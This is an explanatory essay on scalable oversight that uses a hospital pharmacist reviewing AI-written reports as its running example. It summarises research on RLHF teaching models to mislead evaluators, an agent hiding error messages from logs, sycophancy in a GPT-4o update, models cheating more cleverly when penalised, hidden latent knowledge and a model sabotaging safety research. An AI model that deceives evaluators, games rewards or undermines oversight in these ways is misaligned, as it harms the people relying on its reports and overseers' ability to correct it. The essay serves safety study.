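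One video in the teaching-video study, on cell division, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, a mistake that a planted-error test would leave out. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they worked alone, and one mentioned not knowing enough biology to judge it. The AI judge caught the mistake. Dong and colleagues had excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, which made the test fair to the experts but removed the kind of error they were least able to catch.

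This matters when an organisation uses planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the pharmacists catch 44% of the planted errors and also find 22 real ones. If real errors are equally easy to find, there were about 50 real errors, and 28 are still in the reports. If the pharmacists catch only 20% of real errors, there were about 110, and 88 remain. The organisation can't tell from the planted errors which estimate is closer.

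A specialist could read a random sample of the approved reports in full and count the mistakes the pharmacists missed. The hospital can also put real mistakes discovered after approval into later tests for pharmacists who haven't seen them. Leike suggests training models to insert flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible, which could produce errors that no person would have thought of. But if the specialist doesn't know enough to recognise a mistake either, it will be missing from her count and from the hospital's records.

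## Training a model on the evaluators' verdicts

The hospital could also send its pharmacists' verdicts to the developer of the report-writing system, who could train the next version on them. If the pharmacists missed an error, the bad report would get through, and training on their verdict would make the next version more likely to write similar reports.

### The outer loop

Training on verdicts adds a slower loop around the rounds of checking:

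1. Evaluators judge a batch of the model's outputs, either by passing or failing each one or by choosing the better of two.
2. The developer fits a reward model that predicts those verdicts.
3. The developer trains the model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.
4. The newly trained model writes a fresh batch of outputs.
5. Evaluators judge the fresh batch, and the developer updates the reward model with their verdicts.

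The reward model stands in for the evaluators because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. When evaluators compare two outputs, A and B, developers commonly assume that:

chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, evaluators should choose A about 73% of the time. The developer fits the scores to the evaluators' actual choices, so the scores measure what evaluators prefer. If evaluators choose a wrong answer over the right one 60% of the time, the wrong answer will score about 0.4 points higher.

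The evaluators can also be AIs. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that an AI usually evaluates the model's actions in one of the two main kinds of alignment training. A blind spot in an AI evaluator causes the same problem as one in a human evaluator.

Fresh verdicts matter because the reward model learned from old outputs and may score new ones wrongly. Suppose it has learned that pharmacists like well-referenced reports, and training on its scores produces reports with 200 citations each. The pharmacists fail these reports, and the next reward model, trained on those verdicts, no longer scores such reports highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes what usually happens when developers keep the same reward model, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation. The reward model's scores keep rising, while quality as people judge it improves at first and then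 often declines.

Repeating the loop reduces overoptimisation but doesn't remove it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators and compared its scores with those used in training. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Starting each round from the original model instead of the latest one was the most robust approach, though it left less room for training to improve the model.

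In that simulation, the gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the results show that fresh verdicts can bring a reward model closer to its evaluators' judgments, but not that those judgments are right. If the pharmacists can't tell that a statistical analysis is faulty, they will pass it in the fifth batch as they did in the first.

### Why a rising pass rate can mislead

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators pass 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they pass 450 correct ones and 150 wrong ones, so 75% of the passed answers are correct. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing and evaluators pass 60% of them, the passed answers include the same 450 correct ones but 300 wrong ones, so only 60% are correct. The model would appear to have improved, because the overall pass rate rises from 60% to 75%.

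This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose half of the wrong answers have an obvious flaw and never pass, while the other half read well and pass 60% of the time, which gives the original average of 30%. Training rewards only the wrong answers that read well. If it eliminates the obviously flawed ones, all the remaining wrong answers read well, and 60% of them pass.

Training may still do more good than harm if the model also learns to answer correctly more often. In the last row below, its accuracy rises to 75%, as it would if the new model reproduced the mix of correct and incorrect answers that the evaluators had passed.

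| | Answers that are correct | Wrong answers that pass | All answers that pass | Passed answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| After training, if accuracy can't improve | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| After training, if accuracy improves too | 75% | 60% | 82.5% | 82% |

With wrong answers this convincing, the model would have to get two-thirds of its answers right to keep the passed answers as reliable as before. The developer can't tell from the pass rate whether the model has done so, because the pass rate rises either way. To find out, someone has to establish the correct answers for a sample.

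Training the model also makes earlier measurements of the evaluators outdated. In this example, they caught 70% of wrong answers before training and catch only 40% afterwards, although they are just as careful. A hospital that tested its pharmacists on one version of the system would need to test them again on the next, using that version's mistakes.

### An experiment and its critics

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect with human evaluators. They trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered two-option questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a set of difficult coding problems.

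Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork judged the reading answers. They could see the story but had only three minutes, too little time to read all of it carefully. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators saw answers from before and after training but didn't know which were which.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY stories and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. In a pilot, evaluators had usually written only two or three simple tests.

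| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements about QuALITY | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Someone tossing a coin would accept half of the wrong answers, so on the reading task the trained model's arguments left evaluators worse off than if they had guessed.

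Evaluators described what had fooled them. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, and its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on programs written before the training, so they weren't making less effort.

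For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, and that this kind of training doesn't always make mistakes more convincing.

How much this shows about ordinary RLHF is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They found that the reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut each story so short that, according to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The model being trained therefore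 mostly had to guess, and in their rerun of the original code it ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out which change mattered, they kept the newer model and the reasoning step, but again hid the story from the reward model and cut it short for the model being trained. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the missing text largely explains why the original model didn't learn to answer correctly. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so their test does not support the claim that the missing text alone caused it.

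They also did not repeat the human study, so they don't know whether people would have found the retrained model's mistakes more convincing. The programming result has held up better. The code cut off the end of roughly a third of the problems, but the critics write on LessWrong that they would be somewhat surprised if this and similar flaws explained most of the effect.

In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team says that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power. The team says it deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to read it. That is a reasonable way to represent hard-to-check outputs, but the original paper didn't mention this reason, and the reply doesn't explain why the model being trained couldn't see the evidence either.

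The two experiments resemble the last two rows of the earlier table. When neither the reward model nor the trained model had access to the evidence, accuracy couldn't improve and the mistakes became more convincing, but accuracy improved when both had access. Neither team tested the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which the model can find the right answer but its evaluators can't check it.

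### When evaluators see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses a setting where an agent sees everything and an evaluator sees only some of it, such as a log. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and prefers whichever behaviour seems better given that belief. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it finds the behaviour that looks best to her, which may not be the best one.

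They define two ways in which this can go wrong, both measured against the best behaviour:

- In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the results by more on average, and the behaviour looks better to her than the best behaviour would.
- In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the results by less on average, but the effort to impress her makes the real results worse.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if RLHF settles on a suboptimal behaviour and the best behaviour isn't among those that look best to the evaluator. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

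Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can stop error messages from reaching the log. If the log is empty, the evaluator doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose, using made-up values, that not trying is worth 0, a failure with an error message is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody learns what went wrong. If she thinks that 20% of empty logs hide a failure, she values an empty log at 0.2 × −6, or −1.2. That is better than −5, so training favours hiding errors. Training would favour showing errors only if she thought that more than five in six empty logs hid a failure.

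In the example of overjustification, an agent can install a program that gives no message if installation succeeds and always gives an error message if it fails. Installation succeeds 90% of the time. The agent can also request a long log that proves the installation worked, but the evaluator would rather not read it. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 without the log and 4 with it, and a failed or skipped one is worth 0. The table shows the average value of each behaviour, first in reality and then as it appears to the evaluator.

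| What the agent does | Real value | If she thinks 60% of empty logs mean success | If she thinks 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs without the long log | 4.5 | 2.7 | 4.05 |
| Installs with the long log | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A sceptical evaluator gives the highest rating to an agent that produces the long log, which is overjustification. A trusting evaluator gives it to one that skips the installation, which is deceptive inflation again. Installing without the long log is the best behaviour, but no level of trust would lead the evaluator to rate it highest, because skipping the installation leaves the same empty log with no risk of an error message. The evaluator could solve this by checking something other than the log, such as a list of the programs on the computer.

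If the evaluator can't get more access, the developer can try to account for what she couldn't see when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF failed. It found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices fitted several sets of preferences, so even unlimited data couldn't have shown which set was hers. The method also requires the developer to know what the evaluator believes when she sees each log, although small errors about this do little damage when her choices fit only one set of preferences.

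These are proofs and very small simulations, so they show how the failures arise but not how common they are. The failures occur even though the modeled evaluator judges consistently and gives unlimited feedback. Real evaluators would probably do worse.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward a model for misleading people. They say this has already happened in deployed systems, though the ratings came from users rather than paid evaluators. OpenAI has described a related case, in which user ratings probably helped teach a model to flatter people.

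On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

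In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains its models on several reward signals and that this update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, though each had looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no test that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

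Before the release, OpenAI had tested the new version against the old one with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. The test relied partly on thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on those ratings whether or not its answers have improved, so the result was only weak evidence of improvement.

OpenAI's other tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests it required before a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking a release over this kind of concern even when the user comparisons look good.

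This case differs from the reading experiment because spotting flattery requires no special knowledge or access to hidden evidence. The ratings recorded whether people liked a reply when they read it, before they could know how the advice would turn out. In an earlier statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Rating advice after its consequences

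One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that someone who rates advice straight away has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice can distort this prediction. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulate the consequences instead. A user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a second model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator then gives a rating. The chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating, as long as the second model doesn't use the chatbot's claims to work out the consequences.

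The tests used chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products but the customer couldn't. Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have done scored 0.8.

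With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real score fell below zero. With ratings given after the simulated consequences, both rose. In one example, a customer wanted 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them had it, while the one trained on later ratings said that none did.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated both the customers and the evaluators during training, so the result depends on how well it imitates people. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study in which real participants made better choices and were more satisfied with the chatbots trained on later ratings.

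It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but using the method on the pharmacist's report would require simulating what half the usual dose does to patients with reduced kidney function, which is the question in dispute. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation don't reward the chatbot for deceiving, because its answers can't influence them. But if the simulation wrongly shows patients doing well on a dose that is too low, training will teach the chatbot to recommend that dose, although it won't reward a more persuasive defence of it. The method therefore works best when evaluators can't foresee the consequences of an answer but somebody can work them out afterwards.

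### Training for answers that are easier to check

Developers can instead try to make the answers easier for evaluators to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* by training three kinds of model in repeated rounds. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong ones that fooled it. In each new round, the verifier trained on more convincing wrong solutions.

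As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training used only small verifiers and no human ratings. This is encouraging for evaluators who can't read everything. But people became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so training against small verifiers also produced mistakes that humans were less likely to catch.

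The two provers differed because their reward depended on whether the solution was correct, so developers need training problems with known answers. They hope a model trained on those problems will keep writing clearly on problems nobody can mark. Kirchner and colleagues tested a different question, whether the benefit carried over from small verifiers to people.

### Keeping some evidence out of training

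A third approach is to accept that training will weaken whatever signal it uses, and to keep another signal out of training. In the earlier example, 60% of passed answers were correct after training. Suppose evaluators then apply a second check that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and whose errors are independent of the first check's. Of the answers that pass both checks, 82% are correct. If the developer had also trained on the second check, and 60% of wrong answers now passed it, only 69% of the answers that pass both would be correct.

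OpenAI recommends something similar for models' written reasoning, which can reveal a plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Its guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not be shown the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If graders could penalise incriminating reasoning, a model might learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway. People would then lose a way to detect misbehaviour, and the reasoning may also become less revealing for other reasons.

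The guidelines also recommend that developers clean up the training tasks and penalise models that cheat, so that training doesn't reward exploits. OpenAI describes them as early and expects them to change. The guidelines don't report an experiment, so the evidence for withholding reasoning is weaker than the evidence for hindsight ratings or checkable answers.

The rule has also been hard to follow. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by a researcher at Redwood Research, reports that graders saw the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during some of their training. OpenAI argued that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic mistakenly exposed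 about 8% of its models' reasoning to the reward. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

The hospital could apply the same principle to people's verdicts by sending the pharmacists' verdicts to the developer for training but keeping the specialist's findings from her sample of approved reports out of the reward model. The hospital could then use her findings to check whether a rising pass rate meant better reports.

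But she would have to limit how the developer used her verdicts. If the developer trained 20 versions of the system and released whichever did best on her sample, her verdicts would be shaping the system too. The winning version might be the most accurate, or the one whose mistakes she was least able to see. She should check that version on new reports, and a second specialist should check those reports too if possible.

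## When the evaluator cannot verify the answer

Sometimes a second specialist can't tell whether the report is right either. In that case, what the pharmacist should do depends on why she can't check the half dose.

| Why she can't check it | Example | What more rounds can do |
|---|---|---|
| The check costs too much | A statistician could redo the analysis, but it would take a month | Test a random part of the work, which limits how much of it can be wrong |
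| The evidence is out of reach | The company that ran the trials won't release the patient-level data | Work out which data would settle the question and who holds it |
| She lacks the concepts | The analysis uses a method that nobody at the hospital has studied | Teach her enough to check some steps, or find consequences she does understand |
| There is no agreed truth | The half dose has fewer side effects but controls the disease less well, and patients disagree about which matters more | Separate the factual claims from the value judgement |

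More rounds help most when the only obstacle to checking an answer is the work involved, because each round completes part of the check. They help least when the evidence is missing. If a sound analysis and an invented one would have produced the same report and the same replies, the evaluator cannot tell them apart, however many questions she asks.

If the evaluator lacks the concepts needed to check an answer, the model can teach her, but then she learns the subject from the system she is trying to judge. She can compare its lessons with a textbook. That works for a statistical method she could learn in a week, but not for a field that takes years to learn.

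Even perfect evidence wouldn't settle a question that has no agreed true answer. Zhang and colleagues' acceptance rule excludes statements without a definite truth value, so no number of passed checks could show that the half dose is "worth it". The pharmacist can still check how many patients in a survey preferred each trade-off, and let the patient decide.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

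A long argument can be wrong even though every step anyone examines looks sound. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after trials in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could win with an argument whose flaw neither side could find.

A number puzzle shows how this can happen. Suppose a model claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. If the number has factors, one of them must have about 300 digits or fewer. The model claims that neither half of that range contains a factor. Its opponent chooses which half to dispute, and the model splits that half in the same way. They repeat this until only one candidate is left, after about 1,000 splits, and the evaluator can check it with a single division.

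The opponent wins only if it chooses the right half every time. It can detect that the claim is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But factoring the number would take far too long with any known method on an ordinary computer, so the opponent has to guess which half to choose. It will almost certainly end at a candidate that doesn't divide the number, and the evaluator will find that the dishonest model's claim about that candidate is correct.

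Questioning the dishonest model wouldn't expose the flaw, because it can't locate the factor either. In this puzzle, the opponent could show the evaluator the quick test instead, but in many real disputes it would have no second argument that she could follow.

An evaluator has good reason to reject a long argument even when she is nearly sure of each step. If an argument has 100 independent steps and she gives each one a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But a sound argument of that length looks just as doubtful to her as a flawed one. She can't accept both without giving a dishonest model an easy way to win, but if she rejects both, she loses every true conclusion that needs a long argument.

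### When the model knows more than it says

An obfuscated argument may contain a mistake that neither model can locate. In other cases, the difficulty is getting a model to report an answer it already has. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but may not report.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows the diamond in place. The system may have detected the theft. If the owners ask whether the diamond is safe, the system could report the theft, or it could give the answer that a person looking at the picture would believe.

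Training may not favour honest answers over answers that match what people believe. Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 questions, and the people who supply the answers get 100 of them wrong. An honest model that can answer every question correctly will match 9,900 of their answers. A model that predicts what those people believe will match all 10,000, so training favours the predictor. If the developers remove the 100 mistakes, the two models score the same, and training favours neither.

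Better evaluators don't necessarily solve this. If the owners use a second camera or another AI system to help them label the training examples, a model can learn to predict what they would believe with that help. Extra rounds of questions don't necessarily solve it either, because a model that predicts their beliefs well can also keep its replies consistent.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to make training favour the honest model. One was to penalise answers that take a lot of computation, since imitating a person's reasoning might take more computation than reporting a known fact. But reporting might take more if the model represents the world very differently from a person, because it would first have to translate. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and they could describe a way for each proposal to fail. Their analysis doesn't show that ordinary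 training usually produces a model that gives the answers people want to hear.

Leike describes related experiments at OpenAI in which a small model supervised a larger one. The larger model was trained on the small model's labels, including its mistakes. On a range of language tasks, the larger model did better than its supervisor, so it was not just copying the labels but drawing on something they didn't contain. But it hardly improved on its supervisor at judging which of two replies is better, which is what a reward model does.

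Leike takes this as some evidence that RLHF won't scale once people become the weak supervisors. He points out that people differ from small models, so the comparison is an analogy. A model can also fail to beat its supervisor because it doesn't know the answer.

 

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that a more capable model will be better at behaving well when tested, but not clearly better at avoiding thoughts about the test. He expects the problem to get worse for anyone who judges only behaviour. He also wants developers to train models directly to report what they intend and know. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is pessimistic about existing fixes and says models trained to get high scores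 sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

### Protocols that leave the evaluator less to check

The original debate proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would factor the 600-digit number and dispute the correct half every time. Obfuscated arguments arise when debaters have realistic limits, so later theorists have looked for strategies that an honest model could carry out within those limits.

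Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed one in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). They start from a procedure that a person could in principle follow, making many small judgements. One model writes out every step. The other also follows the procedure and points to a step that the first got wrong, and the evaluator checks only that step. In the number puzzle, the procedure would be the quick test for primes. A model that lied about the result would have to write at least one wrong step, and its opponent could find that step by running the test.

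The honest model needs to do roughly as much work as the procedure takes, even against an opponent with far more computing power. But somebody must be able to write the task as a procedure whose steps people can judge. If a model reaches an answer through something more like intuition, there may be no such procedure.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers gave the models different jobs. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the disputed subclaim until they reach something the evaluator can judge. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad argument, only give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong. Showing that an estimate is wrong is hard for a prover that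 doesn't know where the flaw is either.

An honest model can then win with about as much computing power as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the probability of the conclusion much. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be true isn't stable. Lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37% if the steps are independent, and to zero if exactly one of them must be false. The same change would barely affect the conclusion of an argument that rests on 100 independent pieces of evidence and needs only most of them to hold. The protocol therefore doesn't guarantee that an honest model can win when the only argument for a true claim is unstable, as many mathematical proofs are.

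Both protocols assume that one of the two models is honest. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports removing that assumption for a narrower class of tasks.

 

Some results stay the same even if a small share of the judgements behind them are wrong. Suppose a model reads 10,000 customer letters, labels each one, and reports that most are complaints. If only 30% are really complaints, the model must have mislabelled at least 2,000 letters to reach that result. An evaluator who checks 14 letters at random would then have at most a 4.4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of finding no mistakes. She doesn't need a second model, but she does need grounds for believing that the true share of complaints isn't close to half.

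The model must commit to its list before the evaluator draws the letters. In a very large task the list is too long for her to read, and a dishonest model could make up each verdict when she asks for it, taking her earlier questions into account. The rewinding protocol prevents this by saving the model's state. The evaluator asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another, so the model has no record of her earlier questions when it answers. A mathematical check confirms that the listed verdicts give the claimed result. Bowman and colleagues' participants did something similar by hand when they reset the conversation between questions. The protection fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the evaluator doesn't rewind.

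*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* reports a preliminary test on images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier used six pixels of an image to vote on whether it showed a given digit, and the result was the majority of as many as 67 million such votes. The verifier, a program, checked a median of about 76 votes, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. With 67 million votes, checking took about an eighth as long as counting them all would have, but below about seven million votes, counting was faster. The model's part took about 60 times as long as a plain count.

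These savings matter most when a check exists but takes too much work. Zhang and colleagues note that in doubly-efficient debate and the single-prover protocols, human judgements define what is correct. If people would misread the letters, the protocol will confirm the misreading. For a question with no agreed truth, the protocol could at best establish what a particular group of people would decide. If nobody can break an answer into judgements that people can make, the protocol has nothing to sample.

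### Is judging an answer easier than producing one?

Most scalable oversight rests on the idea that people can judge work they couldn't have done. Leike argues for this using the example of alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. People can do that research themselves, but he expects they could supervise a more capable system by judging its research instead. An AI assistant could then help them judge, and judging the assistant's help should be easier still. The system would only need to be slightly better than people at the research, and trustworthy enough for them to use its results to build the next system.

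Leike applies the same idea to deception. If detecting a hidden flaw is easier than planting one, a monitor that uses its full abilities should catch a similarly capable model that misbehaves. He acknowledges that a model could behave well on most tasks and wait for a rare opportunity to misbehave. He also concedes that alignment research seldom has correct answers to compare against, so it is one of the hard-to-check tasks the method is supposed to solve.

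*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that people could judge such research reliably. Training pushes a system's remaining mistakes towards the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch, and those mistakes may not resemble human ones. Some of the arguments may be too hard for anyone to evaluate. Systems that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree could provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Even if every study were correct, people could combine them into an overconfident judgement that a system is safe.

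Whether judging an answer is easier than finding it also depends on the kind of claim. Finding the two factors of the 600-digit number is practically impossible, but anyone who is given them can check them by multiplying. A claim that something doesn't exist usually can't be checked so easily. To judge whether a program has no security holes, or a drug no rare side effects, a reviewer has to search much as the author did. Many of the claims that matter for safety are of this kind.

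Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone, debated Irving for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), he began by saying he expects superalignment, making far more capable systems safe, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that people can't inspect a superhuman system's plan and tell whether its consequences will be good. The plan would act through a world that nobody fully understands, and it would be useful because it relied on things people hadn't thought of. On this view, an evaluator who approves the plan knows only that it looks good to her.

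Irving's answer to that difficulty is debate, in which an equally capable opponent, rather than the evaluator, would have to find the bad consequences. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote, lists three other requirements: good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and assurance that training has explored enough strategies. Prover–estimator debate solves the problem of obfuscated arguments only when the arguments are stable, and it isn't known whether the important arguments about an AI system's safety are.

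Hubinger takes a position between these two. He thinks that current models are fairly well aligned and that people can still understand what they do by reading the transcripts. People may need an AI assistant for long transcripts, but only because there is so much to read. In his view, the harder problem will come when a model's actions are too complex for people to understand, and success so far is little evidence of how well people will handle it. METR's investigators had the easier problem in July 2026, when they needed a model's help with more text than three people could read. The mathematician who couldn't follow a manuscript on one of his favourite problems may have faced the harder one, though the manuscript may just have been unclear.

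One commenter on the essay replied that oversight can advance in small steps, with each aligned model helping people oversee a slightly more capable one and developers learning from their mistakes along the way. The commenter cited the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues as evidence that such a step works. The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants simply deferring to the model could explain most of the gain on exam questions.

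Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance. He worries that progress is exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. If capability doubles each time, from 10 to 20 to 40, the gap grows from 10 to 20 but the ratio stays at two. His objection therefore depends on whether oversight gets harder with the difference or with the ratio, and nobody has measured that. His other objection seems stronger. A misaligned model that helps to build its successor could sabotage the safety research and align the successor to itself. Every later step would then start from a model that people wrongly trusted.

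### What the evaluator can still do

The pharmacist needs to do something with the report even if nobody can verify it. She has four options.

The evaluator can narrow the claim to something she can check. Instead of "half the usual dose is right for these patients", she could accept that "two trials enrolled these patients, and both reported fewer side effects at the lower dose". The narrower claim may be true without settling what a doctor should prescribe. Colleagues may also see her approval and assume it covers the recommendation, so she should write down which claim she accepted.

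She can wait for outcomes, but people may be harmed in the meantime. Suppose treatment fails in 10% of patients on the usual dose and 15% on the half dose. A trial would need about 680 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and treatment would fail in about 34 more patients on the half dose than on the usual one. Waiting makes more sense for advice that people can easily try and reverse. A bad outcome that takes ten years to appear will come too late to correct the model that gave the advice.

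She can ask someone else to reproduce the result from the original data without seeing the report. This takes as much effort as doing the work again, and she may not be able to get the data. The check is also less useful if the second analyst makes the same mistakes as the first, so a statistician is likely to be a better choice than a second copy of the model.

Finally, she can withhold a verdict. Whether she should depends on how likely the answer is to be right and on what a mistake would cost. If p is that probability, accepting is worth it when:

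p × benefit if right > (1 − p) × harm if wrong

If a wrong answer would do 20 times as much harm as a right one would do good, she needs to be more than 95% sure before accepting a recommendation. At 90%, she would be correct to reject the recommendations, even though she would lose the benefit of nine good ones for each bad one she avoided. Rejecting a recommendation also carries a risk, because the patient will still receive some dose, and the usual one may be worse.

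If the hospital sends its verdicts to the developer, it should separately mark the cases where it withheld one. Counting these as failures would teach the model to avoid true answers that are hard to check, and counting them as passes would reward unverified answers. The developer can leave them out of training, but then the model gets no feedback on the questions where people most need its help.
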